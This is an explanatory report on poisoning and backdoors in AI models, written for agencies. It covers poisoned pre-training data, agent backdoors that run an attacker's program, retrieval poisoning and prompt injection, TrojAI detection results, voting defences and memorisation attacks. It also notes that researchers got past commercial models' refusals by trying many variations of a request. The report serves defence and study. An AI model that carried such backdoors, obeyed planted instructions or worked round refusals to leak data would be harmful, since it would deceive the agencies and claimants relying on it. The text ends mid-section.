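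One dishonest contractor could write 90 of the benefits agency's few thousand sample answers in about a week. The contractor would also have to get hired and escape review, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied this step less than the poisoning of web pages. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training software's settings. In one set of tests, it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights.

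The NSA and its partners suggest that if there are only a few poisoned examples, adding clean training data can "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues tested models with few poisoned examples and found that outnumbering them did not work when the clean data was mixed in at random. But when the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to almost nothing. The guidance should therefore pay more attention to the order of the data.

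Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to speak German. The lists contained no German, and each request for a list mentioned a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the new model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

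The researchers think the model needs contrast to learn the link between the name and the odd behaviour. If every example contains the name and has the same odd source, the examples give no evidence that the name matters. Ordinary examples without the name provide that contrast. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier for handwritten digits. Some of its training pictures had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the share of other digits that the classifier read as sevens when they had the patch rose from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

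The intelligence agency might therefore train a trial model on a batch of labelled pictures from its contractor, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor once engineers merge the batch with the agency's own clean pictures. It would do better to test the merged set. However, Clarke and colleagues used small models and mostly harmless traits, and their poisoned examples made up about 5 percent of the data in the German test, a far greater share than Souly and colleagues used in pre-training. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which covers fine-tuning attacks on GPT-4.1 and several open models, also found that mixing in clean data can weaken the poison. An agency cannot yet assume that adding clean data will either activate a poison or weaken it.

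### From gibberish to harmful actions

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance that its users will notice. An attacker who wanted to mislead an official or steal a file would need to teach the model a harder behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects to broad readings of the 250-document result for this reason. It says the result does not prove that so few documents could plant a complicated data-stealing behaviour in one of the largest models.

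The best evidence on this point comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, on web text, and kept the later stages clean. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in an ordinary request.

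With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests. The figure was 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. In a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9 percent of the time on average. Models with no poison never issued it, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The most effective poison read like normal technical writing, so a filter would have little to detect.

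However, 0.1 percent of this corpus was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500 documents, the success rate ranged from zero to 1.4 percent over 32 attempts. The small number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish was therefore not enough to produce this more dangerous behaviour, at least in models of this size.

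The paper by Hu and colleagues supports the claim that an outsider's text could plant a harmful action, but it does not yet show how many poisoned documents that would take. Hu and colleagues ran three tests with 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger. The attack succeeded 0.6 percent of the time on the smallest model, 20.8 percent on the middle one and 0.8 percent on the largest. The number of poisoned documents can't explain these differences, because it was the same in all three tests. Their share of the training data doesn't explain them either, because the smallest model had the highest share and the lowest success rate. They ran each of these tests only once, and results can vary a lot between runs. Even at the full dose, success rates across three runs of the middle model with the file-location trigger ranged from 24 to 84 percent.

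### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Before companies release a model, they train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Experiments have found that backdoors planted during pre-training can survive this further training, which makes poisoned pre-training data a much greater concern than it would otherwise be.

Souly and colleagues found that further training largely removed the backdoors they had planted. They took models that switched into German and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. But the researchers chose these examples to counter a backdoor they knew about, which a company unaware of a backdoor could not do. Hu and colleagues used general training in instructions, safety and computer tasks that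 was not aimed at the backdoor, and the attack's success rate barely changed, from 92.0 percent after the first stage of this training to 92.7 percent after the last.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Training on chat and safety examples reduced the gap to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after this training and the largest kept under 15 percent, so greater size helped the defender, unlike in Hu and colleagues' tests, where it helped the attacker.

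The difference may arise because chat training covers many ordinary questions, which tends to reduce a general bias, but may never include the rare situation that activates a backdoor. If so, later training protects the document assistant better against slanted web pages than against a hidden trigger. This explanation is a guess because the two studies used different models and measures.

All of these models are small by current standards. The largest model trained from scratch on poisoned data in these studies had 13 billion parameters, and the tests of harmful actions stopped at 4 billion. The leading companies train on far more text and then put their models through much longer additional training. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great at that scale, because attacks succeeded more often as model size increased in their main tests. A defence ministry could reasonably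 adopt that as a working assumption, but results from three sizes of small model are weak evidence for it. Only a company with a very large computing budget could settle the question, because it would have to train a large poisoned model that it could never sell.

### Getting poison past the filters

Souly, Hu and their colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves. A real outsider would first have to get it past the software AI companies use to clean web text. Graf and colleagues studied this route for comments that the public can post under articles and blogs.

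The estimated chance that a planted comment would reach the training data is the product of three rates. About 3.4 percent of the sampled web pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept the planted comment 71.9 percent of the time. After that, 5.5 percent of the pages passed the filters for length, language and quality. The result is about 0.13 percent of all pages crawled, roughly twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters the experiment used. The same method showed that online advertisements would not work for this kind of poisoning, because their content never reaches the extracted text.

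Graf and colleagues inserted comments into saved copies of pages instead of posting them on real websites. This was the ethical choice, but it means that they did not test moderators, spam filters or blocks on automated posting. They accept that their estimate may therefore be too high. They also tested only one published set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

They combine their estimate with the 250-document figure from Souly and colleagues and conclude that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages. This range is uncertain because nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each on a page full of other text, would have the same effect as the documents in the earlier study. The comments averaged about 38 words, while those documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish. The gibberish might also be removed before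 training, because some developers have another model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed nonsense poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

Filters do not seem to detect that poisoned data is false or harmful. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned data through common filters, alongside clean versions of the same data, and the shares that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One widely used quality filter rated 42.6 percent of the deliberately corrupted text from a source called Poison Fountain as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 percent of ordinary English web pages. This kind of filter rewards fluent, tidy writing, even when it is false.

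All of this concerns the models that agencies buy, not the intelligence agency's classified pictures.

### Faults split between components

An attacker could also change the files around the training data and the model without altering either. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split a hidden behaviour between a settings file and a wrapper, the program that prepares a user's question for the model and formats the answer. The behaviour appeared only when both altered files were present, which makes it hard to find by inspecting either one alone. When the behaviour was active, the wrapper changed the answer after the model had produced it. They tried the method on 15 text and image systems.

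This is closer to tampering with software than to poisoning, because the model learns nothing. The demonstration also requires someone to supply a secret key to the running system. A supplier or insider might manage that, but a stranger who only uploads the files to a public library would have trouble. It is still a useful warning to agencies that verify a model's weights but install the accompanying code without checking it.

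### Poisoned documents at the moment of use

Retrieval is an easier target than training. A false passage takes effect at once, it does not have to survive months of later training, and the attacker does not have to guess which company will collect it.

Suppose the benefits agency's index holds 50,000 passages and the software gives the model the five that best match the question. A false passage can affect the answer only if it ranks among those five and the model relies on it over the other four. The remaining 49,995 passages offer no protection because the model doesn't receive them. The size of the collection therefore matters little, as with the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, although here the cause is the ranking.

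In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues placed five false passages for each chosen question into collections of millions of texts, and the model gave their chosen wrong answer about 90 percent of the time. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the question in advance and could supply enough passages to fill all five places in the list of retrieved texts. If the model retrieved one false letter and four accurate manual pages, it would also have accurate text to draw on. The models of 2024 are also well behind those that agencies can buy now, so the result is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it would succeed today.

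Planted text can contain instructions as well as false facts. The model receives the caseworker's question, the agency's instructions and the retrieved passages as one piece of text, so it has to infer from wording and layout that a sentence in a claimant's letter is part of the letter. Sometimes it treats the sentence as an order instead. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a set of simulated office tasks in which emails and files contained planted instructions. The attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases, and a separate program that looked for such instructions cut this to 8 percent. An 8 percent success rate for attacks would still be a serious problem for a benefits agency that handles thousands of letters a day.

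An attacker can also combine poisoned training data with retrieved documents. In some of their tests, Hu and colleagues put the rare string of characters into material attached to a request, such as an extract from a support ticket or a chat message. The largest poisoned model issued the malicious command in only 1.8 percent of single attempts, but for 10.5 percent of these requests it did so at least once in 32 attempts. A backdoor of this type would let an attacker choose when to attack by sending the agency a document.

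Hu and colleagues say that attacks on retrieval collections, unlike their own, assume access that ordinary web users do not have. Ordinary users do lack that access to most private collections, but a benefits agency invites the public to send it documents and has a legal duty to read them.

The damage a planted document can do depends on where it is stored and which files the software searches. A claimant might hide an instruction in a letter to improve the result of their own claim. If the software searches only that claim's file, the damage is limited to that claim, and a caseworker who reads the letter may notice the instruction. If it searches all claimants' files, the letter could affect other people's claims or expose their details. A false page in the manuals would be worse, because every caseworker who asked about the rule it covers would get the same wrong answer. However, normally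 only staff and suppliers can add one.

The risk also depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Hu and colleagues think developers should check an agent's actions before they take effect and require a person's approval for the risky ones, because nobody can guarantee clean data. The document assistant only answers questions, so a caseworker has to act on its answer before a planted instruction can affect a case. If the agency later lets the assistant send letters or change payments, a planted instruction could take effect without a caseworker seeing it first.

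Staff can delete a bad document from the index, and the assistant's next answer will not use it. Cleanup is harder if the agency has been saving the assistant's answers and using them for fine-tuning, because deleting the document does not reverse any changes to the model's weights. In Souly and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough. A single claimant could hardly produce that many, but an organised fraud ring that files hundreds of claims might.

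## Tests of whether tampering can be found in a finished model

Unlike a researcher who has poisoned a model, an agency that buys one does not know which trigger to try, and it can seldom search the training data for it. The intelligence agency can at least open the file of the image model it downloaded, but the benefits agency's staff can only send questions to the vendor's cloud and read the answers.

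Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million, a test on 10,000 pictures has about a 1 percent chance of including it. The agency needs other evidence, which could be either a trace that training left in the weights or the trigger itself, recovered by a search.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The main public evidence on whether this works comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but has learned to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Work began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI, and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. *Trojans in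 Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

The programme's testers, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Four research teams, under Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, wrote programs to detect the backdoored models. The teams practised on a set of labelled models, then sent their programs to NIST, which ran them without a network connection on models hidden from the teams. For each model, the program had to give a probability that it contained a backdoor. Later rounds supplied fewer practice models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, which is closer to what an agency would have.

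The models included image classifiers, object detectors, text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, towards the end, language models with up to 9 billion parameters. AUC, the score used below, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more likely to be poisoned than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The two main methods were weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of poisoning in a model's weights, and trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger.

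| Round | Weight analysis (one team) | Trigger inversion and related methods (best team) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents in varied settings, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | none listed | 1.00 |

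The best inversion scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in the image-classification rounds from 2020 to 2022, and from 0.92 to 0.95 for older kinds of text model. So detection often worked well, at least when the testers had poisoned the models themselves and the teams knew roughly what sort of trigger to expect.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis checks a suspect model without running it. A team first collects many models of the same type that it knows to be clean or poisoned. For each layer, software computes summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It also computes singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A second, much smaller program learns which combinations of figures go with poisoned models and then scores the suspect model. One team's detector processed all the models in under an hour in six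 of the seven rounds for which the team reported times.

A method from the University of California San Diego checks the last layer of an image classifier for traces of tampering. This layer has one row of weights for each class. A trigger that makes the model label any picture a "lorry" has to outweigh the evidence for every other class, so the lorry row tends to have unusually large positive weights. The method adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the highest total and the next by the full range. With invented totals of 10, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 19, Q = (19 − 12) / (19 − 10) = 0.78. This is above the usual cut-off for six values, about 0.63, so the class with a total of 19 is worth checking.

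Tampering is harder to detect in larger models. Training can spread a backdoor over millions of weights, changing each so little that the change is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A detector also has more figures to compute from a larger model, so it needs more reference models to learn from, and each of those costs more to train. TrojAI supplied 1,000 practice models in its first image round and 12 in its first language-model round.

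Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were much easier to spot in models fine-tuned from a known starting point, because a detector could examine the difference between the old and new weights. The intelligence agency could use this method to check whether its labelling contractor had planted something during fine-tuning. However, the comparison would miss any poisoning already present in the downloaded model. A weight detector also yields only a probability, which is weak evidence for accusing a supplier.

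### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion produces something that an analyst can look at. For an image classifier, the basic version goes like this:

1. Take some clean pictures of one class, say tanks, and choose a wrong answer, say "lorry".
2. Lay a random patch over each picture. If x is the picture, p the patch's colours and m a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, the altered picture is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.
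3. Calculate how a tiny change to each value in m and p would affect the probability of "lorry". Adjust the values to raise that probability, with a penalty for large patches.
4. Repeat until the model reads the tanks as lorries or the search stalls.
5. Do the same for other pairs of classes. If one pair flips with a far smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

A scanner has 9,900 ordered pairs of classes to try in a model with 100 classes. Object detectors take even longer to scan because each picture contains many possible boxes. Existing scanners took about 50 hours on average to check one detector, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising pairs and boxes early.

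The search assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. TrojAI's testers broke that assumption with triggers that tinted the whole picture, like a photo filter, and others that worked only in one part of it. One of the teams also designed a poisoning method called GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. It got past detectors that rely on the small adjustments in step 3.

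Finding a trigger is harder still in text, because words can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's color can. The Purdue team addressed this by replacing each word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which software can adjust smoothly. That worked for text classifiers, which have only a few possible answers. But a language model can produce any text, so the searcher knows neither the trigger nor the bad output to look for. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token triggers.

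### A perfect score on language models

Given all this, the Purdue team's perfect score in the April 2024 round is surprising. The team used BAIT, a method that looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. If poisoning has taught a model one fixed reply, the first word of that reply is enough to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of harmless prompts, and flags the model if one start leads to the same near-certain sentence whatever the prompt. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. Three of the tested models were closed OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's public service, so the method does not always need the weights.

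Yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis and call traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The details they give show why the score did not reassure them. The round had only 12 hidden models, too few to represent much variety. The score is still unlikely to be luck, since random guesses would sort six clean and six poisoned models perfectly only about once in 924 tries. The backdoors were also easy to find. Each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply, and the testers noticed that a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would produce the last two words when given the first.

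Every trigger in that round also worked more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, one of the test partners, later ran the four top detectors, which all had perfect scores, on models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The same kind of change had hardly mattered for an older type of question-answering model, where the median drop in score was under 0.05. For a buyer, this is the most worrying result in the report, because an attacker doesn't need a trigger that works 95 percent of the time, and even the roughly 50 percent that Hu and colleagues reached with their largest model would be plenty.

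In a later round, the testers removed the fixed reply. The trigger made a model answer the question correctly and then shift to an advertisement for an imaginary product, newly generated to suit each question. BAIT searches for one recurring sentence, so it would probably find nothing in such a model. The report's table of trigger-inversion scores covers 17 rounds but not this one.

Methods that examine a model's internal state as it runs have so far been better at recognising a known backdoor than at finding an unknown one. In one experiment, researchers recorded a language model's internal state, a long list of numbers, after each layer for prompts that set off the backdoor and prompts that did not. They subtracted the second group's average from the first's to get a direction. A new prompt whose state lies far along that direction has probably activated the backdoor. This test, a linear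 probe, had a median AUC of 0.993 at its best layer, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. But the researchers needed examples containing the trigger to build the probe, and the agency does not have these.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such examples. It breaks a model's internal state into thousands of simpler features, some of which a person can interpret, such as "quantity" or "music". The researchers trained autoencoders on a model whose trigger was the word "playfully" and found no clear difference between the features activated by that word and those activated by a harmless word, "talkative". They say that training the autoencoder with some knowledge of the backdoor might work better, but this again assumes that someone has already found the backdoor.

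### From one kind of model to another

A detector that works on image models usually fails on text models, so the TrojAI teams had to do much new work for each domain. Even within image classification, the best detectors from one round often did poorly on models from another. One team did well in the third numbered round, but none of its entries transferred well to the fourth, although both rounds used the same kind of task. Detectors were also sensitive to training details that vendors seldom disclose, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

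One exception was a detector SRI built for game-playing agents, which examined how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's choices. A poisoned agent showed little aversion to walking into lava. The detector scored 0.99 in the setting it was built for and 0.98 in a varied version without retuning. It may have transferred because it relied on a distorted response to danger, which does not depend on a particular trigger.

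The testers also merged the best detectors from different teams, and the combination had a lower average error than the best single detector in 10 of the first 11 rounds. An agency would benefit from buying scanners from more than one source, if it can afford to maintain them.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

A model can acquire something much like a backdoor without an attacker. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand in fields, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural trojans. A trigger-inversion program will report a backdoor if it finds a small patch of green that makes the model label other animals as cows. In a practical sense the report is correct, because anyone who notices the shortcut can use it. The intelligence agency's recogniser might similarly learn to associate missile launchers with concrete.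 An army could then hide a launcher by parking it on grass, without having to poison the training data.

The testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as tampered with. In most of the rounds they examined, these made up between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. The testers treat them only as possible cases of models with shortcuts, since they had not shown that each one contained a shortcut. Many had undergone stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately distorted inputs to make it more resistant to them. This defense against one kind of attack may therefore make detectors more likely to mistake a clean model for one that has been tampered with.

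Some tools try to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue team, checks whether a recovered trigger only swaps in features that normally distinguish one class from the other, as grass might distinguish pictures of cows. If so, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, because TrojAI poisoned half its models and the real share is surely far lower. If a detector catches 90 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, nine in ten of its alarms would be correct on TrojAI's mixture. An agency that used it to screen 1,000 models, one of them poisoned, should expect about 100 false alarms and would have a 90 percent chance of catching the poisoned model. An alarm would still help the agency decide which models to examine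 more closely, but it couldn't justify cancelling a contract.

### Removing a backdoor

An agency that finds a backdoor in an expensive model may want to repair the model rather than discard it. TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack's success rate that the repair removes by the share of normal performance that remains. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and lowers the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

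On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored 0.94 in one part of the report and 0.97 in another. It corrected the model's internal signals as the model processed each image, without changing the poisoned weights. Pruning suspicious weights, a more permanent repair, scored 0.52.

Results were much worse for language models. In the results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the leading entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after its repairs. Another entry cut that rate to about 40 percent, but its repaired models scored only 25 percent on a four-choice general-knowledge test, no better than guessing. The report concludes that complete removal is unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

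In a newer contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), teams repaired backdoored language models on six tasks and received a score combining usefulness with resistance to the backdoor. The winner averaged 90.98 out of 100, compared with 87.45 for reference models that the organisers had trained on clean data. However, the organisers' simple baseline also beat the clean models on the two text-generation tasks, so outscoring them is less impressive than it appears.

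That baseline averaged the weights of several backdoored models. This can dilute a backdoor that only one of them has, but an agency normally has one model from one vendor. The entrants also knew that every model they received was poisoned. The contest is good evidence that repair has improved since TrojAI's last rounds, but it does not change the report's conclusion about detection in language models.

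### Voting among many models

Some defences don't require anyone to find the poison. Suppose the intelligence agency divides its labelled pictures among 250 separately trained models, using a fixed rule that assigns each picture to exactly one model. All 250 models then vote on each new picture, and for one picture, 170 classify it as a tank and 80 as a lorry.

A poisoned training picture can influence only the model that learned from it, so it can switch at most one vote. Each vote switched from "tank" to "lorry" shrinks the lead of 90 by two. With 44 poisoned pictures, "tank" still wins by at least 126 to 124, and a tie requires at least 45. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, fewer than (a − b)/2 poisoned items cannot change the outcome.

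Unlike the detectors, this is a mathematical guarantee. It holds for any trigger, including one nobody has thought of, and even if the attacker knows how the system works. The number of poisoned items it covers depends on the picture. A vote of 240 to 10 would survive 114 poisoned items, but one of 130 to 120 would survive only four. These numbers roughly halve if attackers can alter existing pictures so that they move from one model to another, since each alteration then affects two models.

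Splitting the data this way reduces accuracy and takes more computing power. Out of 100,000 labelled pictures, each model would be trained on only 400, so it would make more mistakes, which would lead to closer votes and weaker guarantees. Every new picture would need 250 runs instead of one. A dishonest contractor who labels thousands of pictures would easily exceed the limit. The agency could instead use each contractor's work to train a separate model, so that one corrupt firm controls only one vote. With five firms, a four-to-one result would stand even if any one of them were corrupt, but the agency would have to manage five contracts.

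This scheme is poorly suited to foundation models. If all 250 recognisers start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor already in it can sway every vote, and the guarantee covers only the pictures added later. Training 250 foundation models from scratch would avoid that, but splitting a collection of 15 trillion tokens among them would leave each with 60 billion, less than a quarter of what Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model. There is also no obvious way to count votes when 250 models each write a different paragraph about housing supplements. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study would also be far more than a lead of 90 votes can guarantee protection against. They might do no harm if scattered at about one per model, but the scheme doesn't guarantee this.

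### Drift, attack and the dormant backdoor

An agency that cannot rule out a backdoor before deploying a model has to watch for one afterwards. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow decline suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but this rule is hard to apply to a dormant backdoor.

Suppose the recogniser classifies 10,000 vehicles a month, analysts check every answer, and 95 percent are right. Chance alone would make monthly accuracy vary by about 0.2 percentage points, since √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022. If the enemy paints the trigger on 20 tanks, the recogniser makes at most 20 extra mistakes, which lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points. That drop is within the normal monthly variation, even though those 20 tanks may be the ones that matter.

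If an enemy repainted a whole fleet over a year, accuracy would decline slowly and the rule would classify the change as drift. If the enemy instead painted every tank on the eve of an invasion, accuracy would fall abruptly and the rule would correctly suggest an attack, but the warning would come too late to be much use. It would also be hard to interpret, because smoke, damaged vehicles and unfamiliar terrain would lower accuracy in the same week.

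The mistakes themselves are more informative than how quickly they accumulate. If the missed tanks share a painted pattern, an analyst can erase it from the pictures and run the recogniser on them again. If it now finds the tanks, the pattern caused the misses. A natural trojan, which arises without tampering, would behave the same way, so the agency would still have to trace where the model learned the association. It could, for instance, retrain the model without one supplier's pictures and see whether the fault disappears.

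All of this assumes somebody knows that the recogniser missed the tanks. Analysts could check a random sample of the pictures it marked as empty. But if 20 in a million of those pictures show a tank, a sample of 10,000 has only about an 18 percent chance of including one.

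## Experiments that recover sensitive data from trained models

A model without a backdoor can still reveal its training data. A model can predict most of its training text by learning only general patterns, such as the usual layout of a benefits letter. But no general pattern predicts a claimant's phone number, so training can improve that prediction only by encoding the number in the weights. Researchers call this memorisation, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2019 that it occurs in language models.

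NCSC-NZ's edition of the Australian-led guidance lists three attacks that reveal information about a model's training data. Training-data extraction gets a model to output examples it was trained on. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Model inversion recovers general features of the data rather than any single record.

| Attack | Document assistant | Image recogniser |
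|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | A user gets the model to produce a claimant's phone number or part of a medical report. | The model outputs labels, so it cannot recite a picture. A version that writes reports could repeat lines from secret ones. |
| Membership inference | An employer who holds a worker's letter learns that it was in a set of disability claims. | A foreign army tests commercial pictures of its own bases and learns which ones the agency studied. |
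| Model inversion | An outsider learns what a typical rejected claim looks like. | An outsider reconstructs a typical "launcher", which hints at the angle and detail of the agency's pictures. |

Inverting an image model works much like searching for a trigger. Software starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the model classifies them as a launcher with high confidence. The result is a composite that may not resemble any real picture. The experiments below all used text models, so they are weak evidence about how much an attacker could recover from the recogniser.

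### What counts as extraction

A match between a model's output and its training data can be a coincidence. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum length for a match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A match is also not evidence of memorisation if the prompt supplies the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that told a model to repeat a passage. The model reproduced 70.1 percent of passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of passages from outside it, so the high score did not reflect memorisation.

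Cooper thinks that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) made both mistakes. Its headline result is that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some books. That figure is best ignored, because it counts matching runs as short as five words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that may have leaked the books' wording. Cooper accepts that the longest runs, of hundreds of words, are genuine, and that fine-tuning can expose material a model memorised earlier.

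For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and repeatedly asked for more. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and used a stricter standard, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In each model's best run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 percent, Grok 3 70.3 percent and GPT-4.1 4.0 percent. Settings differed between these runs, and most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

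Famous novels are easy to extract because the web holds many copies of them, whereas a claimant's letter may exist only in one agency's files. The study is more useful as evidence about vendors' safeguards. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers got past the refusals by automatically trying many variations of the request. Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages do not describe current products.

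### Repetition, timing and fine-tuning

Researchers have to control a model's training data to learn what makes private details recoverable. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text to which they had added made-up biographies, each repeated between one and 256 times. When a biography appeared 16 times, an attacker who already knew most of it could get the missing details from the larger model with close to 100 percent accuracy, but an attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

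The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation when the researchers trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Extra clean text therefore protects secrets, though it did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The finished model had not memorised biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised those from the last quarter better than biographies spread throughout. This makes fine-tuning risky for agencies, because it comes last and uses small datasets.

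In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between one and 50 times each. They then gave each model the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced it. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9 percent of the details that appeared five times and 88.1 percent of those that appeared ten times. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the figures were 16.4 and 64.4 percent. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the details that appeared ten times but 61.7 percent of those that appeared 50 times. A claimant's phone number might easily appear ten times in a benefits file, because claimants enter it on every form.

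Repeating a detail in training data can make it more likely to leak, but repetition alone doesn't reliably predict which details will leak. When Noor and colleagues repeated the same 50 details more often, the share they could extract rose from zero at one copy to 98 percent at 50 copies. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that repetition explained less than 24 percent of the variation in what an attacker could extract. These findings are compatible because the first compares the same details at different repetition counts, while records in a real dataset also differ in other ways that matter. An agency that only removes duplicates will therefore miss some of the details at risk.

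Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, looked for those other differences. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a million passages, using each passage once. When given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model produced the next 50 exactly for 0.015 percent of web passages and 4.6 percent of emails. The email figure probably overstates the leakage of secrets, since much of what models memorise from email is standard text such as disclaimers. Across another family of models, the memorised share grew with model size N as N^0.39 to N^0.83, so a model ten times larger would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as much.

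Borkar and colleagues also trained a program to predict, before fine-tuning, which passages a model would memorise. Removing the riskiest 10 percent cut the share of passages memorised from 3.72 to 1.87 percent for computer code and from 0.039 percent to zero for web text. Removing a random 10 percent made little difference. An agency could use such a program to decide which files to leave out, but it would still need to protect the ones it kept.

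### Testing whether a record was used

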